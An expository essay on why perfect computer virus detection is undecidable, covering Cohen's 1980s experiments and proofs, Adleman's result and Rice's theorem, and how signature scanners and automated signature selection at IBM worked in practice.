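# The undecidability of computer virus detection and how antivirus software worked anyway

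## Viruses, programs and undecidable questions

Antivirus software examines the files and running programs on a computer, tries to pick out the harmful ones, and blocks or removes them. Companies began selling it around 1987. By then Fred Cohen, as a graduate student at the University of Southern California, had proved that a perfect version was impossible. Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) shows that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it is a virus.

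Antivirus products sold despite the undecidability of virus detection. *Preparing for the epidemic*, a New Zealand newspaper report of October 1988, described one programmer's new virus checker, priced at $150 before tax, and mentioned that other antivirus software was already easy to get. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) still advised organisations to put antivirus software on every machine for which a satisfactory product existed, but warned that infections would happen regardless.

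Cohen's theorem concerns a detector that is right about every possible program. Customers only need one that is right about most of the programs they actually encounter, which is a much weaker requirement.

### Viruses and other malware

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) treated infection as the essential feature. If user A's word processor carries a virus and user B runs it, the virus can use B's permissions to copy itself into B's programs. Anyone who then runs one of those infected programs can spread the virus further in the same way.

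A worm also copies itself, but it is a complete program that needs no host, and it usually spreads without any action by the user. A Trojan horse does not copy itself, but looks harmless while hiding a malicious purpose. Malware is the general word for any software made to act against the interests of the computer's owner. Souppaya and Scarfone listed viruses, worms and Trojan horses among the classic categories of malware, but thought the labels had become much less useful by 2013 because so much malware combined several methods. They advised organisations not to spend much time sorting incidents into these categories.

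A virus is not necessarily malware. Cohen sketched one that asks the user's permission, compresses a program file to save disk space, and attaches itself to the file so that it can decompress the program at each run. It is a virus because it infects programs, but the owner may find it useful. Cohen cited studies suggesting that it could save over half the space that program files occupy, though the programs would start more slowly.

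It is possible to prove things about viruses because the definition of a virus refers only to what a program does. Harm is harder to define. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. The same code could be malware, an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose, or a nuisance that the owner knowingly accepted in exchange for something else.

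### Programs as data

A computer stores a program as a string of bytes, just as it stores a photograph or a letter. Someone who copies, emails or compresses a program file is treating it as data. The bytes act as instructions only when a processor or another program interprets them that way. As Cohen put it, information has meaning only in its interpretation. Even a text document can contain programs. If the word processor can run macros (small programs stored inside the document), opening a letter may run a program, and macro viruses spread this way.

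The idea is older than electronic computers. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. He showed how to write any such table as a whole number. In his code, the rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes 3133253117. A four-rule machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever becomes a 47-digit number. He then designed a universal machine, which reads the encoded rules of any machine from its tape and imitates it step by step. The computer scientist Marion describes the universal machine as an interpreter because it executes a program by reading data. Ordinary computers are universal in the same sense, except that their memory is limited.

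One program can therefore inspect another, as a virus scanner does. A program can also work on its own text. Marion mentions quines, short programs that print their own source code, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that gives a general method for building programs that refer to themselves. Viruses rely on self-reference to copy themselves, and the central proof about what programs cannot do relies on it too.

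### The halting problem

A decision procedure is a program that always stops and gives the right yes or no for every input. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no decision procedure exists for it. Turing devised his machines to attack one such question in logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that he used them to prove that no general method settles every instance of it. The best-known undecidable question in computing is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

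Evans considers two obvious ways to try to determine whether a program will ever stop. One is to run the program and wait. But a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next step, and the same holds for any other limit. The other is to check whether the machine's entire state, including its memory, ever matches an earlier one, in which case the program will loop forever. This catches many endless programs but misses others, such as one that keeps moving along an unlimited tape, writing 0 on each new square, and so never returns to an earlier state.

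The failure of two methods proves little. To rule out every method, suppose that somebody has written a decision procedure called `halts`, and use it to build this program:

```
program contrary:
    if halts(contrary) = yes
        then loop for ever
        else stop
```

The program `contrary` runs `halts` on its own text and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If `halts` returns yes, `contrary` loops forever, so the right answer was no. If `halts` returns no, `contrary` stops, so the right answer was yes. If `halts` never returns an answer, it is not a decision procedure. So no one can write a correct `halts`, whatever method it uses.

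Many readers suspect that some other part of `contrary` is the impossible one. Evans concedes that the informal argument leaves this open and that a careful proof has to construct every part explicitly. But the other parts are just a test, a loop, and a program with access to its own text, all of which are ordinary. Turing constructed the parts at the level of individual machine tables, for the closely related question of whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever. He avoided the shortest proof because it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". When Christopher Strachey presented a short proof for ordinary programs in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, *An impossible program* (1965), several people wrote in to disagree, as egdaylight recounts. There has been little reason for doubt since Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability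 of the Halting Problem*, led a theorem-proving program through the argument, supplying definitions and intermediate lemmas while the program checked the steps.

A better objection is that real computers have finite memory. A machine with finite memory and no fresh input has a limited number of possible states. If it runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. Counting steps would therefore decide the halting problem for such a machine. Evans's example, a very small computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, has 2^131072 possible states. That number has about 39,500 digits (his essay mistakenly gives 81), so the method works in theory but not in practice.

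No method can settle every instance of an undecidable problem, but trying every candidate solution will eventually settle any NP-complete problem. This search can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the input. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

### Reduction and Rice's theorem

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction. To reduce problem A to problem B is to show that a solver for B could be used to solve A. If A has no solver, then B can't have one either.

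Turing used the method in the same paper to show that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. If such a tester existed, it could be applied to any machine M and to a series of altered copies of M. The first copy replaces M's first 0 with another symbol, the second replaces the first two, and so on. M prints 0 infinitely often exactly when M and all the copies print a 0. A further machine could apply the tester to M and each copy in turn, and print a 0 only if it found one that never prints a 0. Applying the tester to this further machine would determine whether M prints 0 infinitely often. The same steps work for 1, and the two results together would determine whether M prints digits for ever, which Turing had just proved that no machine can decide.

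Evans applies reduction to viruses. Suppose that `detect_virus` is a decision procedure for the question whether a program infects other files. Then two short definitions produce the impossible `halts`:

```
make_virus(P):
    run P, diverting its file changes to a throwaway copy
    then infect a real file

halts(P):
    return detect_virus(make_virus(P))
```

If P stops, the program that `make_virus` builds goes on to the second line and infects a file, so `detect_virus` must answer yes. If P never stops, the second line never runs, and the answer must be no. Either way the answer is also the right answer to whether P halts. The throwaway copy is there because P might itself be a virus that runs for ever. Without that precaution `detect_virus` would correctly answer yes, and `halts` would wrongly report that P stops. (Cohen's own proof was direct and did not go through the halting problem.)

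The argument would work equally well with "send a message" as the last step instead of infection. Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, is the general result that every property of what programs compute is undecidable unless all programs have it or none does. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, so it is possible to decide whether a file contains a particular run of bytes. It also rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. Any given program either has the property or doesn't, and people can often find out which, sometimes for a whole class of programs at once. For example, a program that never jumps back to an earlier instruction always finishes. Turing noted in a footnote that one can often settle the matter for certain classes of machines, although no general process covers them all.

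Experts sometimes drop this qualification. Marion explains how to construct a virus whose copies all differ and concludes that "viruses cannot be detected". This conclusion is too strong, because although a comparison with one fixed copy will miss the others, another method might still detect them.

### False positives, false negatives and no answer

A detector can fail by reporting a harmless item as harmful (a false positive), reporting a harmful item as harmless (a false negative), or giving no answer. The theorems rule out only a detector that never does any of the three.

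A virus detector can easily avoid any two of three failures: raising false alarms, missing viruses and not giving an answer. If it calls every program harmless, it always answers and never raises a false alarm. If it calls every program a virus, it always answers and never misses one. If it simulates each program and reports a virus only when an infection occurs, it is never wrong, but it may run forever on a harmless program. None of these detectors would sell. A commercial scanner has to finish in reasonable time, so its makers must set a limit and choose a verdict for programs that exceed it. This replaces missing answers with either false alarms or missed viruses, depending on the verdict they choose.

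Cohen accepted this trade-off in the same text as the impossibility proof. He was willing to flag some programs that are not viruses, and to miss some that are, in order to catch a large number. Evans observes that vendors balance false alarms that annoy customers against viruses that get through. The tolerable rate of false alarms is low. On a computer with 500,000 harmless files, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would raise five false alarms in a full scan, and any of the five flagged files might be one that the computer needs in order to start.

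Undecidability does not determine how often these errors occur in practice. A detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, its makers could add a list of the exceptions and have a perfect detector, which undecidability rules out. But infinitely many programs will never be written, and the errors could in principle all be among those. Whether they are depends on the software people actually write, including software meant to evade the detector, so no theorem about all possible programs can answer that question.

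The theorems also do not rule out defences that change a program instead of judging it. The first line of `make_virus` is an example. It sends all of a program's file changes to a throwaway copy, so the program cannot infect anything, whatever its author intended. The program also cannot save the user's work, so a practical version has to allow some changes and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such a defence could not be perfect. He argues that the difficulty is defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to block all of it without also blocking what useful programs do.

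## 1983–1989: Cohen's experiments and the proof that no program detects every virus

The first experiments with viruses began as a demonstration for a weekly seminar on computer security. Cohen thought of the demonstration on 3 November 1983, and Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, suggested the name "virus". Cohen had a virus ready after eight hours of work on a VAX 11/750, a Unix minicomputer that many people used at once. He got permission for experiments within a week and demonstrated the virus on 10 November. According to Alive Magazine's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, the paper on this work first appeared at the IFIPsec 84 conference. The 1987 journal version contains both the experiments and the impossibility proof.

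### Five attacks on a shared computer

Cohen put the virus at the start of `vd`, a new program that displayed Unix structures as pictures, and announced `vd` on the system's bulletin board. Nobody knew how fast `vd` should run, so a short delay would not look odd. Each infection took less than half a second, and users did not notice. When an administrator ran an infected program, the virus had permission to do anything.

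In each of five attacks, Cohen gained all system rights in under an hour. The attacks took less than 30 minutes on average, and the fastest took less than five. Even people who knew an attack was under way were infected. Cohen had expected the attacks to succeed, but not so quickly.

As precautions, he also triggered every infection by hand, had the virus report its progress instead of doing damage, and kept its code in separately encrypted pieces. The times therefore depend mostly on how soon a privileged user ran an infected program, on one machine whose users were accustomed to trying out each other's software. The virus exploited no programming error and used only actions the system allowed its users to take, which was the point of the experiment.

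The administrators then banned all further security experiments on the machine, including a plan to add logging that could have traced a virus. Cohen and others had prototype viruses for three more operating systems. These could find files, infect them and spread from one user to another. An experienced user of one system wrote his in six hours. A novice on another took 20 hours without help, and a novice on the third took 30 hours working with an experienced programmer. After months of negotiation, the administrators refused to allow the experiments, and the security officer would not read the proposals.

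In August 1984 Cohen did get permission to record how users of a VAX Unix system shared programs. From such records he estimated how far a virus would spread from different kinds of account on two systems:

| System | Where the virus starts | Accounts in this class | Users it reaches, on average | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System accounts | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | Administrators | 1 | 1 | 0 |
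| 1 | Ordinary users | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | System accounts | 5 | 160 | 1 |
| 2 | Administrators | 7 | 78 | 120 |
| 2 | Ordinary users | 7 | 24 | 600 |

The times are measured from when the next users log in. Cohen warned that the averages are misleading, because a virus that reaches the "root" account, which has full access, immediately controls the whole machine. Taking this into account, he estimated that takeover would take about one minute. These figures are estimates from a small amount of data, and they exclude users with whom nobody shared anything. The records also showed that a few users accounted for most of the sharing, and the chief administrator was surprised by some of them. Protecting those few users would greatly slow a virus, and Cohen suggested that administrators use a separate account for everyday work.

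### Military access rules and the case for isolation

In July 1984 Cohen had two weeks to try a virus on a more strictly controlled computer, a Univac 1108 that enforced the Bell–LaPadula rules for protecting military secrets. Under these rules a user cannot read information above his own security level or write information to a lower one, so secrets can't leak downwards. But he can read information from lower levels, so if he runs a low-level program that carries a virus, the virus moves up to his level without breaking a rule.

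Cohen had never used an 1108, and the programmer who helped him had not used one in five years. The virus made its first infection after 18 hours at the terminal. After 26 hours, Cohen demonstrated it to about ten administrators, programmers and security officers, and it spread between users and from a lower security level to a higher one. It consisted of five lines of assembly code, about 200 lines of Fortran and about 50 lines of command files. It was slow, taking about 20 seconds per infection, and it left traces. The machine was reserved for the test and had only accounts created for that purpose, so the trial gives no takeover time to compare with the Unix figures. It showed that rules against leaking secrets do not stop a virus from spreading to higher security levels.

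The Biba model uses the opposite rules. A user cannot read information less trustworthy than his own level or write to a higher one, so a virus cannot spread to more trustworthy levels. But if a system applies both sets of rules to the same levels, no information can pass between them.

Cohen concluded from this that a virus can spread as far as information can flow if users can share information, pass on what they receive, and run it as a program. Removing any one of these conditions limits the virus. A mail system that can only display files cannot infect anything, but nobody can develop software on it. A system without sharing confines each virus to one user, but its users cannot benefit from each other's work.

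Restricting how far information can travel looked more promising. In one of Cohen's schemes, each piece of information carries a count of how often users have shared it. Output takes the highest count among its inputs, each sharing adds one, and the system blocks anything above a limit. If a user shares a file with count 8 into a process with count 2, the process's count rises to 9. With a limit of one, user A can use what B wrote without worrying about whom B trusts, because nothing that B received from C can reach A. Keeping the counts exact is hard, because tracing the precise flow of information is NP-complete. A faster method has to be cautious, so it marks harmless information as unusable, and users can share less and less.

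Cohen concluded that isolation was the only policy anyone could prove safe at the time, but that it was usually unacceptable. People who insisted on sharing would have to find and remove viruses.

### The contradictory virus

Suppose that D is a decision procedure for viruses. Cohen built a program around D which, in simplified form, looks like this:

```
program CV:
    1   if D(CV) = no then
    2       infect another program
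    3       if the trigger condition holds, do damage
    4   carry on with the host program
```

Line 1 passes the program's own text to D. A virus needs that text anyway to copy itself. Marion describes such programs with the equation v = Viral_Spec(v), where v is the virus and Viral_Spec specifies what to do with a text, such as appending it to every PDF file. Kleene's theorem on self-reference guarantees that this equation has a solution.

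Line 2 runs only if D returns "no". Line 3 makes the program a realistic piece of malware but has no role in the proof, because the definition of a virus does not mention harm. Line 4 always runs, so the user gets the program he meant to start.

If D returns yes, CV skips to line 4 and infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns no, CV infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. If D never returns an answer, CV never gets past line 1, and D is not a decision procedure.

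The proof uses only D's verdict. 3OHA's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) restricts the proof to detectors that examine a program without running it, but this restriction is unnecessary. A detector that simulates CV will reach line 1 and start simulating D, which simulates CV, and so on. If the detector has a time limit, it will eventually stop simulating and give a verdict, and CV will do the opposite. Without a time limit, it will never give a verdict. The proof does not apply only if the detector makes no prediction and instead intervenes when the real program reaches line 2.

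An attacker can build CV against any scanner he can obtain, and commercial scanners are easy to obtain. But the scanner's maker can choose which mistake it makes. If the scanner reports CV as a virus, CV stays harmless, and the only error is a false alarm about a program that nobody needs. CV alone would therefore hardly trouble a customer, but it matters because it shows that no detector can be perfect. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, responded by defining a different question, a risk assessment for security hazards that is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

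### A detector that is itself a virus

In 1991, Franz Steinparz pointed out a gap in the proof. Selçuk, Orhan and Batur explain in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that Cohen's argument assumes D is not itself a virus. If D infects files whenever it runs, CV infects files at line 1 by calling D. D can then answer yes, and the answer is correct even though CV skips line 2, because CV has already infected files.

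Selçuk and colleagues call this a minor flaw. Having CV run D with all file changes diverted to a throwaway copy fixes it, because the call to D then infects nothing and the contradiction returns. Nobody would buy a scanner that infects files, but Cohen thought that removing a virus from a running system might require a remover that spreads faster than the virus, and he was developing a simple "antibody" that evolved.

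Cohen repaired the proof himself in *Computational Aspects of Computer Viruses* (1989) by reducing the halting problem to virus detection. Evans's reduction, described in the previous section, shows why Steinparz's objection no longer applies. The program being examined runs an arbitrary program P and then infects other files, and it never calls the detector. Even if the detector infects a few files while it works, its answer is still correct, and the reduction uses only that answer.

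Three examples show why P's file changes have to go to a throwaway copy:

| P | Does P stop? | Detector's answer if P can change real files | Detector's answer if P's changes go to a throwaway copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a greeting and stops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loops for ever | No | No | No |
| Infects a file, then loops for ever | No | Yes | No |

The detector is right about the combined program in every case, but the reduction also requires its answer to match the second column. In the last row, it does so only when P works on the throwaway copy. P must also be able to find its own changes in that copy. If they were simply discarded, a program that writes a value to a file and loops until it reads the value back could run for ever when it should stop.

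(Evans prints a `not` before the detector's answer in his formulas for `halts`. It reverses the result and contradicts his explanation, so it must be a slip.)

### Does the formal proof describe real viruses?

The 1989 proof met a different objection, which concerned the machine it used. *Modeling Computer Viruses* (van Zelst, 2008) examined the formal definition that Cohen introduced in his doctoral thesis and reused in the 1989 paper. The definition treats a virus as a string of symbols on the tape of a Turing machine. A set of strings is "viral" for a machine if, whenever the machine reaches one of them in its starting state, it later writes a string from the set elsewhere on the tape. Using a set allows for viruses that change as they copy themselves.

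But a Turing machine has no files. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns had already objected in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection* (1998) that it has no "other" program to infect, even if its tape holds several interleaved programs. Van Zelst showed that the definition can depart far from ordinary usage. If a machine never returns to its starting state and always lengthens its input by more than two symbols, the set of all strings up to a given length is viral for that machine. A single symbol counts as an evolved copy of a string a hundred symbols long. The definition also excludes a virus whose descendants stop being infectious after a few generations. He concluded that Cohen's formal results have no bearing on computer viruses and that someone would have to prove the undecidability of detection in a better model.

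His criticism of the model is persuasive, but the impossibility of perfect detection doesn't depend on that model. Evans's reduction needs only a computer that can run one program after another and let programs change files. Thimbleby and colleagues reached a similar result in a framework with named programs and a changing computer state. They found that telling an original program from a doctored one is at least as hard as deciding whether two functions are equal, which is undecidable. They added that asking whether a program is a virus makes no sense without specifying the computer it runs on, since a program infects only what it finds there.

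### Two variants of one virus

A scanner might also try to recognise a virus by comparing it with a known specimen. Cohen described a virus that defeats simple comparison by inserting random statements, such as an assignment to an unused variable, between the statements it needs, which produces an enormous number of possible variants. He then proved that no decision procedure can determine whether two variants of a program are equivalent.

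This proof works like the first. Let D now be a procedure that decides whether two programs are equivalent. At each infection, Cohen's virus randomly produces one of two variants, P1 or P2. They are identical except for one line, which prints 1 in P1 and 0 in P2 if D finds the two variants equivalent. If D finds them equivalent, they print different things, so they are not equivalent. If D finds that they differ, neither prints anything, so they behave alike.

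The result is correct, but a scanner rarely needs to settle that question. P1 and P2 are both viruses whatever D returns, and they share every line but one, so a program that searches for the shared lines will catch both. Cohen himself noted that the two have the same viral effects and differ only in side effects. The proof still rules out a general method for recognising everything equivalent to a given specimen, which would have been the most convenient kind of scanner.

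The difficulty of judging whether two programs are equivalent can also work against an attacker. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had described a doctored compiler (a program that translates source code into a program the machine can run). When it compiled the login program, it added a secret entrance for its author, and when it compiled a new version of itself, it passed on the same behaviour. It therefore had to recognise both programs. Cohen's countermeasure was to write a login program and a compiler so unlike the originals that the "best AI program of the day" could not detect the equivalence in the time that compiling takes. The doctored compiler would then compile them without adding anything. He admitted that someone who knew exactly how the attack recognised its targets could avoid it much more simply.

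### Detection by behaviour

Cohen thought that detecting a virus by watching what a program does, instead of judging it in advance, was also undecidable. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is, he wrote, a virus under his definition, because it modifies another program to include an evolved version of itself. It does this only when someone feeds it the right source code. To tell whether a given run will be viral, a detector has to recognise such source code by its appearance, which is undecidable.

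In one step of the 1984 version, Cohen wrote that precise detection by behaviour "depends on" precise detection by appearance. In 1987 he changed this to "leads to". Only the later wording gives a valid reduction, because ruling out a precise behavioural detector requires showing that it would supply a precise detector by appearance, which is impossible. Showing that one way of building a behavioural detector needs an impossible component does not rule out other ways of building it.

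Even with the better wording the argument is weak, partly because it is doubtful that the compiler is a virus. It translates whatever source code someone gives it. It produces a chess program from a chess program's source code and a compiler from its own, but the new compiler's design comes from that source code. The compiler does not clearly fit Evans's narrower definition, under which a virus copies its own code into another program. Thompson's doctored compiler is a clearer case, because it adds something that is not in the source code.

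The argument also assumes that a behavioural detector has to predict what a program will do, but a monitor can wait until the compiler tries to write a program file and judge that one act. It can always enforce the rule "block every change to an existing program file" without solving an undecidable problem, but not "block the change if the new contents are an evolved version of the program making it", because the proof about variants shows that no program can recognise every evolved version. Cohen's conclusion therefore holds for infection as he defined it, which includes every kind of evolved copy, but not for rules about specific acts. This largely explains why Evans later saw no theoretical barrier to a perfect behavioural defence.

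A monitor that blocks all changes to program files would make a programmer's work impossible. Thimbleby and colleagues observed that someone developing a compiler legitimately replaces system resources and recompiles programs, which is technically hard to distinguish from sabotage. More computing power would not help, because the difference depends on what the user wanted. Cohen had also written that a virus requests the same services as any other program, so the detector's maker has to define which uses of them are legitimate.

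### Adleman's stronger result

Adleman, who had supplied the name "virus", published *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* in 1988. He treated a virus as a transformation that takes any program and returns an infected version of it. On a given input, the infected version may do damage that does not depend on the host program, imitate the host, or do the host's work while infecting other programs. He proved that the set of all such viruses is Pi-2-complete.

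Pi-2-complete questions are harder than the halting problem. If a program ever stops or infects a file, running it for long enough will confirm this, but no method can always confirm that it never will. A Pi-2 question has the form "for every x, is there a y such that ...?", where a program can check each pair of x and y. An example is whether a program stops on every input, where x is the input and y is the step at which it stops. Running the program cannot confirm this, because there are infinitely many inputs to try, and cannot refute it, because a run that has not yet stopped may still do so. A Pi-2 question is "complete" if every other Pi-2 question reduces to it, so none of them is harder.

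Given a virus T, in Adleman's sense, and any program E, one can build a new transformation that takes a program, runs E with that program as input, discards the result, and then does what T does. If E stops on every input, the new transformation works exactly like T and is a virus. If E fails to stop on even one input, the transformation never returns an infected version of that program, so it is not a virus. Anyone who could recognise viruses could therefore tell whether E stops on every input.

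The label therefore adds two things to "undecidable". First, even with unlimited time, no program can eventually confirm every virus without ever confirming a non-virus, and no program can eventually clear every non-virus without ever clearing a virus. Second, even a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem would not make virus detection decidable.

The extra difficulty matters less to scanner makers than it seems, because it comes from Adleman's requirement that a virus handle every possible host. A real virus that infects one kind of file and crashes on another would not meet his definition, although users would still want it detected. Under the everyday definition, a program needs to infect only one host to count as a virus, and deciding whether it does is only as hard as the halting problem.

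### Cohen's proposals for imperfect detection

The paper containing Cohen's proof also described several imperfect ways to detect viruses. The simplest relied on the line `1234567`, which his example virus put at the start of each infected file to avoid infecting it twice. He wrote a replacement for the command that runs programs, and it refused to run any file that began with this line. As 3OHA points out, the line is a signature, though Cohen did not use the word.

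He also noted that an attacker could respond by changing the line to `123456`. From such exchanges he concluded that defenders can detect any particular virus with a suitable scheme, but attackers can write a virus that evades any particular scheme. (The first claim was too optimistic in theory, because David Chess and Steve White later described a virus that no program detects without error.) He expected viruses and defences to evolve against each other, as diseases and their hosts do, and thought users would be safer with a variety of defences than if everyone used the same one.

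Cohen's second approach was statistical. He wanted a definition of suspicious use that a program could check quickly, even if it raised some false alarms and missed some viruses. Events that are rare in normal use are informative when they happen, so a system could count them and raise an alarm above a threshold. For each file, it could keep a list of every user who had affected it. A user whose name appeared on the lists for many other people's files, or spread to new lists unusually fast, would deserve a closer look.

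An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the virus below it. Cohen suggested adjusting the threshold so that an attacker could not easily work it out, and conceded that each side could keep responding to the other. But a virus that stays below the threshold must infect less often, so the threshold slows its spread even when the system fails to detect it. A well-chosen threshold need not interfere with legitimate work. The method requires a good knowledge of normal behaviour, which Cohen expected to vary between systems. It also requires records that the systems he examined did not keep. None even recorded who owned a program that someone else was running.

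Removing a virus was also difficult, because a virus can reinfect newly cleaned programs if the system stays in use during the clean-up. Cohen proposed isolating a few users at a time and cleaning their files while everyone else kept working. If nobody could tell which files were infected, an administrator could delete everything written since the virus arrived. But if the virus had waited a long time before doing any damage, the administrator would have to delete the backups too.

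## 1987–1991: Signature scanners and integrity checkers

The viruses that created a market for detectors spread between personal computers on floppy disks. *A Brief History of PC Viruses* (Solomon) traces them to 1986, when two programmers named Basit and Amjad realised that a PC starting up with a floppy disk in its drive runs a small program from the disk's boot sector. They replaced that program with a virus, called Brain, that stayed in memory, copied itself to every floppy disk the PC then used, and labelled the disks "(c) Brain". *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) dates the first infection to January 1986. *A History Of Computer Viruses* (Highland, 1997) reports that Brain struck the University of Delaware in October 1987, Lehigh University found a different virus in November, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found the Friday the 13th virus in December. The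 popular press began to notice viruses that autumn.

Cohen's Unix virus gained privileges only when a privileged user ran an infected program. A PC virus had no privileges to gain, because the designers had assumed a single trusted user and let any program change any other. Even so, White, Chess and Kuo (1989) judged in *Coping with Computer Viruses and Related Problems*, an IBM report for managers, that most early viruses had been either fairly benign or slow to spread, although some had reached thousands of machines.

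One of the early products came from S&S, a British company that had been helping customers with outbreaks. *1988 The Game Begins*, the company's account, says a bank or a university could easily have dealt with a virus itself if it had had a decent detector, but none was available. S&S therefore wrote one and sold it with other tools as the Anti-Virus Toolkit. Competitors would have disputed that there was no decent detector, since the New Zealand newspaper report of October 1988 described other antivirus software as easy to get. Symantec announced Norton Anti-Virus for 17 September 1990. The trade journal Virus Bulletin reported that Symantec's UK chairman claimed it could scan a 40-megabyte hard disk in 26 seconds and used this figure to disparage S&S's product.

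### How a signature scanner works

A scanner searches program files, boot sectors and memory for signatures, which are byte patterns taken from known malware. To get a signature, the scanner's makers first need a specimen. Virus collectors, many of them in the antivirus business, shared new specimens within an informal international group. In April 1991 Virus Bulletin reported the creation of CARO, a body through which European researchers could exchange data, tools and virus code.

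An expert then translates the specimen's bytes into readable instructions and works out how it infects files. Kephart, in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, a 1994 paper from IBM, describes the usual choice of signature as a sequence of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes. Every copy of the virus must contain it, and legitimate programs should not. The work took hours or sometimes days. Experts avoided text and stored numbers, because a virus may change these as it runs and an imitator can easily edit them. (Some viruses rewrite their instructions too, which makes a fixed signature much harder to find.)

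A signature can also contain wildcards, positions where any byte will do. *1986-1987 The Prologue* mentions that the author of Cascade, a virus 1,701 bytes long, soon released a version of 1,704 bytes to correct a bug. Suppose that each version used the following instructions to write itself into a file:

```
1,701-byte version    B4 40 B9 A5 06 CD 21
1,704-byte version    B4 40 B9 A8 06 CD 21
pattern               B4 40 B9 ?? 06 CD 21
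```

The two versions differ only in one byte of the length, so a pattern with a wildcard there matches both. But this pattern is too short to use, because it would also match any harmless program that used the same instructions to write between 1,536 and 1,791 bytes. The expert would have to include more of the surrounding code.

The scanner must search for all its signatures quickly. The Boyer–Moore algorithm is fast for a single pattern because it can skip ahead after a mismatch. The computer scientist Spinellis notes that it can often find a pattern of M bytes in a file of N bytes in about N/M steps. Searching a 64,000-byte program for one 16-byte signature would therefore take about 4,000 steps, but searching for 1,500 such signatures one after another would take about 6 million.

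In 1975, Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick had published a way to search for many patterns in one pass. Their method combines all the patterns into a single table. As the scanner reads each byte, it uses the table to keep track of the longest run of most recent bytes that could start a pattern. Suppose two signatures are `3C 90 E8` and `90 E8 07`. After reading `3C 90 E8`, the scanner reports the first signature. Its place in the table also shows that the last two bytes could begin the second, so if the next byte is `07`, it reports that one too, without going back. Scanning the 64,000-byte program takes roughly 64,000 steps however many signatures there are, although the table uses more memory as signatures are added. For a signature with wildcards, the scanner can search for a fixed stretch and check the other bytes when it finds a match.

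The vendor then sends the new signatures to customers, typically in a monthly update on disk, and customers have to install them.

### Why Cohen's theorem does not apply

Checking whether a file contains a given signature is a decidable problem, because a program can compare the signature with the bytes at every position and then stop. Cohen's theorem concerns the different problem of determining whether a file is a virus.

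Scanner makers use the presence or absence of a known signature as evidence of whether a file is infected. A scanner therefore misses a new virus that contains no known signature, and it may flag a harmless file that contains one by chance. Even Cohen's contradictory program, which infects only when the scanner clears it, stops spreading on any machine whose scanner has its signature.

By 1991, some antivirus products looked for changes to files or for suspicious actions. *An Overview of Computer Viruses in a Research Environment* (Bishop, 1991) was therefore too strong in concluding from the undecidability of infection that programs looking for viruses must check for characteristics of known ones.

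### The chance of a false match

Longer signatures are much less likely to match by accident. Spinellis gives the example of an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files, which is likely to contain any given 4-byte pattern. Compressed music looks almost random, and a random 4-byte sequence matches the pattern with probability 1 in 2^32, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. The disk has about 18 billion positions where a match could start, so the expected number of matches is about four, and the chance of no match is under 2%.

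For a 16-byte pattern, the divisor is 2^128, and the expected number of matches falls to about 5 × 10^-29. A scanner with 2,000 signatures of this length would still produce only about 10^-25 false matches on average across the whole disk. With 2,000 four-byte signatures, it would average more than 8,000 false matches on the same disk, and about 19 on a 40-megabyte disk of the kind Symantec used in its advertising.

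A scanner can also allow inexact matches and still produce very few false ones in random data. If it accepts a 16-byte signature with up to one wrong byte, it accepts 4,081 different sequences instead of one. The expected number of false matches per signature rises by the same factor, from 5 × 10^-29 to about 2 × 10^-25.

Programs have more code in common than random data would, because compilers translate similar source code into similar instructions and add the same library routines to many programs. If a virus contains one of these routines and an expert takes the signature from that routine, the scanner will flag every program that contains it, even if the signature is 32 bytes long. Kephart wrote that even the best experts had sometimes chosen signatures that matched legitimate programs. False alarms had led to at least one lawsuit against a major antivirus vendor.

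### Choosing signatures automatically

Jeffrey Kephart and William Arnold developed a statistical method for choosing signatures at IBM. Kephart's patent on it, *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, first filed in January 1993, describes the steps in detail.

The system first makes more copies of the virus by running an infected program on an isolated computer and trying to get the virus to infect "decoys", programs that exist only for this purpose. It then compares the infected decoys to find the stretches that are the same in every copy, and keeps those that contain instructions. Every run of, say, 16 bytes within these stretches is a candidate signature.

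It then estimates how likely each candidate is to turn up in ordinary software, using a large collection of uninfected programs, half a gigabyte in IBM's case. Most 16-byte sequences never occur in any such collection, so counting them would not show which are safest. The system instead counts short sequences and combines the results. For three bytes A, B and C, the estimate is

p(ABC) ≈ p(AB) × p(BC) / p(B)

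Suppose that AB makes up 1 in 1,000 of the two-byte sequences in the collection, BC makes up 1 in 2,000, and B makes up 1 in 100 of the single bytes. C then follows B one time in 20, so the estimate for ABC is 1 in 20,000. Where the system has enough real counts, it uses them for sequences of up to about five or eight bytes, and it extends the estimate to the full signature in the same way. It ranks the candidate with the lowest estimate first.

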